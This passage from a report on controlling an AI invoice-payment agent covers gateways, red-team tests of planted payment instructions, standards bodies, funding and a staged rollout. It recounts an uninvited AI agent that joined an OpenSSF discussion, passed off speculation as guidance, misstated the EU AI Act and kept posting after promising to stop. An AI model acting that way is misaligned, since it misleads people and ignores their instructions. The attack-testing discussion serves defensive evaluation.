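The company can estimate how often the rule wrongly blocks payments by replaying 300 genuine invoices from last year. If the rule blocks none, the true rate is probably below 1%, provided that next year's invoices are similar. An outside team should then get the rule, the source code and a fixed number of attempts to make the agent pay a test account. If 60 varied attempts all fail, the same arithmetic gives an upper limit of about 5% on the attack success rate, but only for attacks like the ones the team tried. A better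 attacker may try something quite different, so the team's notes on its attempts are as useful as the estimate.

The company should repeat the quick tests whenever it changes the policy, the gateway or a pinned package. When it switches to a new model, it should do another round of testing with the outside team, because the new model may respond differently to planted text.

### The Scaling Trust Arena

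A single company can't easily test what happens when many agents from different organisations trade with and attack one another. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) plans to run such tests in the Scaling Trust Arena, part of a programme with nearly £50 million in funding. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, the Arena will be a physical space in Britain where AI agents run organisations in a small economy, making payments, operating machines and selling real products. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, while red teams will earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses. The prize pool is several million pounds.

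This design would measure attack success and wrongly blocked tasks together, because a team will lose money to the red teams if it accepts every invoice and will do poor business if it refuses every trade to stay safe. Unlike in a fixed benchmark, attackers can also change their methods as the defences change.

The Arena has produced no results yet. ARIA is building it with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design, has published an initial specification for comment, and expects to open it in early 2027. The prizes will partly determine how well its results apply to a real accounts department. If breaking a payment gateway earns a red team less than other attacks do, a gateway could survive the competition because no team spent much time attacking it.

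## Hosting, standards and adoption by organisations

A company that puts a gateway between its invoice agent and its bank will need people to maintain that gateway for years, because MCP will change, researchers will find new bypasses, and the gateway's dependencies will need updates. Much of this software is less than two years old and depends on one company or a handful of people, so organisations should find out who maintains a tool before relying on it.

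### Foundations that host the tools

Open-source projects often move to a non-profit foundation, which sets rules for making decisions so that no single company controls the project. The Linux Foundation launched one for agents, the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), in December 2025. *Open Source and the Future of AI* (Carter and Hermansen, 2026) lists its three original projects: Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, OpenAI's AGENTS.md (a format for instructions to coding agents) and Goose, an agent from the payments company Block.

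The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) had ten projects by 22 October 2026, including four it announced that day (AAIF, 2026): Agent Skills from Anthropic, Open Responses from OpenAI, OpenEnv from Hugging Face and OpenSandbox from Alibaba. Three projects matter most for control. Agent Router and agentgateway sit between agents and their tools, where software can check a call, and OpenSandbox gives agents an isolated place to run code. None of the ten is mainly a policy engine, a receipt format or an attestation system.

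One reason may be that AAIF used to admit only projects already in wide production use, which new governance tools rarely are. *Catch Them Early* (Surtani, 2026) describes a new Sandbox phase for younger projects. To enter, a project needs working software, an active maintainer, and either some outside interest or a convincing reason to exist. To move up to the next phase, it needs production use by two unaffiliated organisations, code contributions from at least two organisations over six months, and an accepted plan for growth. If a project hasn't applied to move up within twelve months, the technical committee discusses archiving it.

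Sandbox projects get no funding, marketing or security scanning from AAIF, so a bank can't take the foundation's name on a gateway as evidence that anyone has examined the code. Promotion to the next phase is better evidence, because it means at least two organisations run the software and have an interest in fixing it.

The Linux Foundation provides governance for TRACE, the record format for attested agents, and the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, hosts the technical work, according to Decipher's *Linux Foundation Backs New TRACE AI Security Standard* (2026). The Linux Foundation also took on the Agent Name Service in November. The IETF publishes standards rather than products, and has standardised SCITT but none of the related proposals for agents.

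### The toolkit's search for a home

When Microsoft (2026) released the Agent Governance Toolkit in April, it described agent governance as "too important to be controlled by any single vendor" and said it hoped to move the project to a foundation. It appears not to have done so yet. The toolkit wasn't on the project list of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which hosts projects such as Sigstore, in late June, or among the ten projects on the Agentic AI Foundation's list in early December.

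On 20 April, an index kept by the Agent Governance Toolkit project (2026) listed open proposals to seven outside bodies, some for hosting and some for other kinds of cooperation. Six days later, Siddique (2026) publicly submitted the project's application to OpenSSF, titled *Propose Agent Governance Toolkit for Sandbox stage*.

Michael Lieberman, a member of OpenSSF's technical council, liked the project but called the submission "a bit misleading". It had counted maintainers as external contributors and described software a few months old as "production-grade". Lieberman also thought the figure of 9,500 tests meant little by itself. Siddique accepted the criticism and cut the list of maintainers to three, all at Microsoft. Within about a week, the list had grown to six people from four organisations. But in September Rubin Lake found that one maintainer did most of the work, so adding maintainers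 doesn't seem to have spread the workload much.

Lieberman then noticed a parallel application to AAIF and pointed out that a project can go to only one foundation. Siddique replied that the team wanted to hear from both. The OpenSSF application was still open in May.

An uninvited AI agent also took part in the same discussion. Its account offered advice on how to speed up the review, and another council member replied that OpenSSF's process contained nothing of the kind and asked whether the account was a bot. The account confirmed that it was an AI and admitted that it had presented speculation as guidance. After the council member told it to leave, it promised to stop posting, but then posted a message in French that concluded it should not post. The account later posted a final apology, which said that the agent had now been restricted from the site.

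### One person and several vendors

Microsoft credits Imran Siddique with creating the Agent Governance Toolkit, and in April the toolkit's list of maintainers listed Siddique as project lead for all packages. By late June Siddique had left for OPAQUE, the confidential computing company that contributed TRACE to the Linux Foundation two months later. Siddique's GitHub profile lists the new job as Chief Platform Officer. According to OPAQUE, Siddique has led its work on Confidential MCP, which extends the toolkit's policies with cryptographic evidence that they were enforced.

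This helps because someone who knows how the policy engine works is well placed to design evidence about it. But one person has therefore shaped both the toolkit and the software meant to prove that its rules ran. If that person overlooked a way around the gateway, the evidence format may miss it too. Surtani considers a sole maintainer with sudden popularity to be in the highest-risk position in open source. The toolkit has more than one maintainer, but its creator left for another employer within four months of the first commit to Microsoft's repository.

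TRACE's backers also have a commercial interest in it. AMD and Intel make the processors it relies on, Microsoft rents them out, and OPAQUE sells software for them. OPAQUE has raised $24 million at a valuation of $300 million, according to an announcement that Intel's investment arm published. These interests don't make the format bad, and chipmakers have to take part because only they can sign for their chips. But these firms are unlikely to be the first to tell a bank that bank statements would be enough.

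The company can limit its dependence on the toolkit by keeping its rules in a language that other software can run. If Microsoft dropped the toolkit, the payment rule in Rego would still work in Open Policy Agent after some changes to its inputs. Rules that use the toolkit's trust scores would be much harder to move, since no other product calculates the same score. Anyone may copy and maintain the toolkit under its licence, but an accounts department is unlikely to want to do so.

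### Five records of one payment

The payment of 4,800 euros could produce a record in at least five of the proposed formats:

| Format | What it records | Who looks after it |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE | The software, policy and hardware behind a call or session | Linux Foundation and Coalition for Secure AI |
| Farley's signed decision receipts | The policy's verdict | An individual IETF draft |
| Emirdag's SCITT profile | One important action, in an independent custodian's log | An individual IETF draft |
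| Agent conversation records | Messages, tool results and visible reasoning | An individual IETF draft |
| Sello | The call as the bank received it | The project's developer |

Most of these formats record different things, so they compete less than they seem to, and an investigator might want all five. But each has its own way of identifying an agent and hashing a request. To show that five records concern the same payment, the investigator has to match them by hand or write software to do it.

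A bank with thousands of business customers can't maintain software to check every format its customers choose, which is a good reason to settle on a few formats soon. Carter and Hermansen report that participants at a Linux Foundation forum in February 2026 worried that agent identity systems would split into incompatible groups. Surtani draws a similar lesson from OpenTracing and OpenCensus, two competing projects for tracing requests through large software systems. They eventually merged, and Surtani attributes the difficulty to governance, not technology.

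But the current drafts still contain mistakes that early adoption would spread, such as the missing processor report in TRACE's sample record and the guessable hashes in Emirdag's format. These are easy to correct while few companies use the formats. Partnership on AI's *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* similarly recommends that policymakers gather evidence through supervised trials before they write detailed regulations, because nobody yet knows enough about how people will use agents.

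Shared tests can settle some questions early, such as whether to write 4800 or 4800.00. A supporter of Farley's format reported in the OpenSSF discussion that more than 14 independent implementations gave byte-for-byte identical output on a public test suite. Identical output doesn't show that the format records enough, because every implementation could produce the same receipt with the amount missing.

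It therefore seems best to agree soon on names, exact byte formats and signatures, and to leave the contents open for longer. TRACE partly follows this approach. The Linux Foundation lists six existing standards that TRACE builds on, including SPIFFE for names, SLSA for software builds and SCITT for logs.

The invoice company doesn't need to wait for one format to become standard. It can keep the original request, the verdict and the bank's reply, and convert them later into whichever format its auditor wants. But it can't go back and sign old records as of the time they were made, so it should sign its records from the start.

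### Grants for tools and research

Britain's ARIA has budgeted £49.8 million for its Scaling Trust programme. The *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) describes plans to give four to six teams between £200,000 and £2 million each for open-source tools that let agents deal securely with strangers. These grants would total at most £12 million, about a quarter of the budget. Three research centres would get roughly £2 million to £3 million each. Teams must publish their software under both the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which allow commercial use. Winners in the Scaling Trust Arena must publish their agents to collect prize money.

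ARIA expected to focus its tooling grants on components that negotiate between agents and design security protocols, which are not the tools the invoice company needs first. It also wants a component that turns a record of an agent's actions into a short, convincing statement. This is much closer to what the bank wants, but ARIA gave it less emphasis.

There may also be a gap between development and use. ARIA planned to sign the first contracts by June 2026, and tooling projects last a year at most, but its separate funding for adoption isn't due until mid-2027. A team on a six-month grant could finish long before there is money to help companies install its software. ARIA may renew good projects. It also now considers new applications in quarterly batches, though it expects to fund only a few.

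The Cooperative AI Foundation prefers work that tests and strengthens existing protocols over work that replaces them. Its topics include how to revoke a copied agent's identity and how to settle disputes when an agreement breaks down. Schmidt Sciences' call *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* is broader but uses the same description of agent infrastructure. It excludes commercial products, defences for individual agents against planted instructions, and solutions in which one operator controls every agent. A better policy engine for a company's own agent would therefore probably not qualify, but a better way for a bank to check a stranger's agent could.

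All three funders mainly pay for new work rather than duller maintenance tasks, such as reviewing patches and answering vulnerability reports. ARIA plans to pay people who find flaws in the tools it funds, but somebody also has to fix those flaws after the grant ends. LiteLLM's two compromised releases in 2026 suggest that established projects most need help with maintenance.

### How many organisations use these controls

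Far more is known about companies' plans for using agents than about how companies control agents. Decipher cites a January 2026 report by the consultancy Deloitte in which three quarters of companies planned to deploy agents within two years. Of those companies, 21% said they had a mature model for governing agents.

That figure is weak evidence about controls because the companies rated themselves. "Mature" could describe a written policy that nobody enforces or a gateway that checks every payment. The figure doesn't show how many companies keep a list of their agents, restrict what they can do, or log their actions. Deloitte also sells advice on these problems. A more useful survey would ask whether a company can name every agent with access to its bank account, and when its software last blocked an agent.

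Linux Foundation Research interviewed 25 business leaders, founders and advisers with ties to the foundation's communities. According to Wladawsky-Berger's *How Should Enterprises Transition to the Agentic Era?*, the research found that agents can now do useful work and that the harder questions concern trust, accountability and cost. Interviews with such a group can show which problems companies run into, but not how common those problems are.

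Download counts are even harder to interpret, because automated build systems can download the same package many times a day. TRACE's software library had nearly 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks. Siddique's OpenSSF application reported more than 214,000 downloads a month for the toolkit, spread over 42 packages, an average of about 5,000 each. It also reported 52,949 copies of the toolkit's repository in two weeks but only 23,129 page views, so machines probably made many of the copies.

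Accounts of real deployments contain few results. At the Linux Foundation's forum, participants described agents that check and change network settings, and a group of three hospital agents that direct patients to the right doctor. In the hospital example, an agent trying to limit insurance costs could argue endlessly with one trying to maximise care. Carter and Hermansen give no error rates or counts of blocked actions for either system. The best measurements of governance tools therefore still come from tests and demonstrations. A convincing case study would report how many actions the agents took in a year, how many the controls refused, how many refusals were wrong, and which failures the controls did not prevent.

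Some relying parties refuse to deal with agents at all. The forum report cites eBay, which has banned them from its marketplace. If the bank also banned agents, none of the company's evidence would help.

### Logging laws and official guidance

When the toolkit launched in April, Microsoft warned that the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would start in August 2026 and that Colorado's AI law would become enforceable in June. Neither date was settled, because the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk duties and Colorado had already postponed its law once. A company budgeting for either law would do better to check the dates in force than to rely on a product announcement.

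The invoice agent probably falls outside both sets of duties. The EU's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit assessment, but not paying suppliers. Colorado's law, as passed in 2024, covered important decisions about consumers, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. The duties could still apply to the same company if it used another agent to screen job applicants.

Article 12 of the EU Act, as adopted in 2024, requires such a system to record events automatically. Organisations that use the system generally have to keep any logs they control for at least six months. In the OpenSSF discussion, the uninvited AI account claimed that this article requires signed evidence of each enforcement decision. The article doesn't mention signatures, receipts or trusted hardware. Tamper-evident logs may be a good way to convince a regulator, but a vendor who calls them a legal requirement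 overstates the law.

In the United States, the standards agency NIST has asked for information on agent security. The request imposes no duties, but the answers may influence later guidance. Assessing itself against NIST's questions, the Agent Governance Toolkit project answered "yes" on controls and their maturity but only "partial" on threats specific to agents, because it had few studies of real attacks. Much of the field has likewise built many controls but tested few of them against determined attackers.

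Contracts may affect the invoice company sooner than any of these laws. Carter and Hermansen found that organisations were becoming defensive because there were no clear rules on who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. A bank can set its own rule without waiting for a law. For example, it could refuse to compensate a customer for a payment that an agent made outside an approved gateway.

### An adoption sequence for the invoice agent

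Microsoft suggests starting with the policy engine and adding identity once several agents work together. That order is sensible, but the company should first find out which agents it has and who decides what they may do. The estimates below are illustrative and assume 30 supplier payments a day, or about 7,500 a year, and a suitable gateway that the company has already installed and tested.

| Step | Likely running cost | When to stop and move on |
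|---|---|---|
| List agents and credentials | Two days of staff time | Every payment on last month's bank statement traces to a known person or agent |
| Appoint a rule owner | Half a day, then an hour a month | The owner and a deputy can each explain and change the rule |
| Observe only | Ten working days, with about ten hours of manual approvals | 300 genuine payments cause no wrong refusal, and the rule catches every planted forgery |
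| Enforce | Up to about 19 hours a year on wrong refusals | The failure tests pass, and a month's bank statement shows no payment outside the gateway |
| Handle exceptions | About 15 minutes each | A month passes without a repeated or expired exception |
| Add outside evidence | From almost nothing to a few hundred euros a month | No bank, auditor or insurer would decide differently if it had more |

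The bank statement is a better starting point for the inventory than a questionnaire, because staff may not know about an old script that still holds a credential. The company should ask the bank for every credential that can order a payment and cancel those without an owner. If any payment remains unexplained, the company should find its source before going further.

The **rule owner** should be somebody in accounts, with a developer to write the code. The developer can write Rego code that compares two account numbers but shouldn't decide whether 5,000 euros is the right limit. The owner also needs a deputy because suppliers still expect payment when the owner is on holiday.

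**Observe-only mode.** The gateway now calculates and records a verdict for each payment but doesn't act on it, so a person still has to approve payments, at perhaps two minutes each. If the rule refuses a genuine payment, the owner should correct the rule and restart the count of 300. The company should also set an end date for this stage, because a gateway that only observes blocks no forged payments, even if its dashboards look reassuring for years.

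**Enforcement.** The company can begin with the payee check, which has a clear right answer, and add the limits on amounts a week later. If 1% of genuine payments were wrongly refused, staff would need to sort out 75 a year. At 15 minutes each and 40 euros an hour, that would cost about 750 euros a year, so stopping one forged invoice for 4,800 euros would cover more than six years of this work. Switching the rule off and leaving the agent running would be worse than never having installed the rule. If wrong refusals rise well above 1%, the company should instead return to manual approval until the owner has found the cause.

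**Exceptions.** When a genuine supplier changes its bank account, the gateway will refuse the invoice. Because a forger would also claim to have a new account, someone should call the supplier on a number already on file, then correct the supplier register so that the normal rule allows the payment. If the owner grants an exception instead, it should cover one payment, name the approver and expire within a day. If the same exception comes up three times, the company should change the rule. It should also occasionally plant a false request, because a manager who has approved 50 genuine exceptions in a row may have stopped reading them.

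The cheapest outside evidence is the bank statement, which the company already receives. Each month, someone who doesn't run the gateway can compare it with the log, and any payment that appears only on the statement bypassed the log. Sending the log's root to the auditor every night also costs almost nothing. An attested gateway costs more, about $140 a month for a machine like the one Jin and colleagues used, plus a developer's time. It becomes worthwhile if the bank offers something in return, such as a higher payment limit. Proofs of the model's computation are the lowest priority, because the payee rule protects this payment whichever model proposed it.

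### Small companies

A firm with 20 invoices a month shouldn't copy this sequence. A person can approve all 20 in about 40 minutes, which is less time than it takes to keep a policy engine up to date. The agent can read the invoices and prepare the payments, and the owner can release them in the bank's app, so the agent never needs a credential that moves money.

If the firm outgrows this arrangement, it will probably rent an agent along with its controls. Carter and Hermansen report a suggestion that larger companies should take responsibility for agents, for instance by insuring their actions, because most users won't host their own. This would suit a small firm if the provider accepted liability in the contract. The firm would still need to be able, without the provider's help, to export its log and to cancel the agent's credentials through the bank.

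A bank that accepted agent payments only from attested gateways could unintentionally put its small customers at a disadvantage. A large company would hardly notice the cost, but a small one might have to give up its agent or buy one from a provider the bank has approved. The bank could avoid this by requiring less evidence for small payments to established suppliers.

### Certificates in place of safety

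Critics of certification worry that companies will pursue the certificate and neglect what it is supposed to show, and the toolkit is a mild example. In May 2026 Siddique reported in an OpenSSF application that the project met all the criteria for the foundation's Best Practices badge. That same month, Microsoft documented that the toolkit allows every action when no policy is loaded. Both can be true because the badge covers how a project develops its software, not which actions a particular installation will block, but a busy buyer could easily miss this difference.

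Badges can also draw money away from better protection. If a bank gives a higher limit to any company with an attested gateway, companies have a reason to pay for attestation before they look for old credentials that an attacker could use.

Without certificates, the bank would have to rely on its customers' promises or their size, because it can't inspect thousands of them itself. The objection to certificates is strongest against broad labels such as "governed" or "trusted". It is much weaker against a certificate that covers one checkable fact, such as that a named version of the payment rule was enforced on every request through a named gateway during November.

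The bank can also test whether the agent behaves as its certificate predicts. With the company's agreement, it could send the invoice agent a forged invoice a few times a year, with a test account as the payee, without telling the accounts department when. If the agent paid it, the company would lose its higher limit until it found the fault, even if the certificate was still valid.
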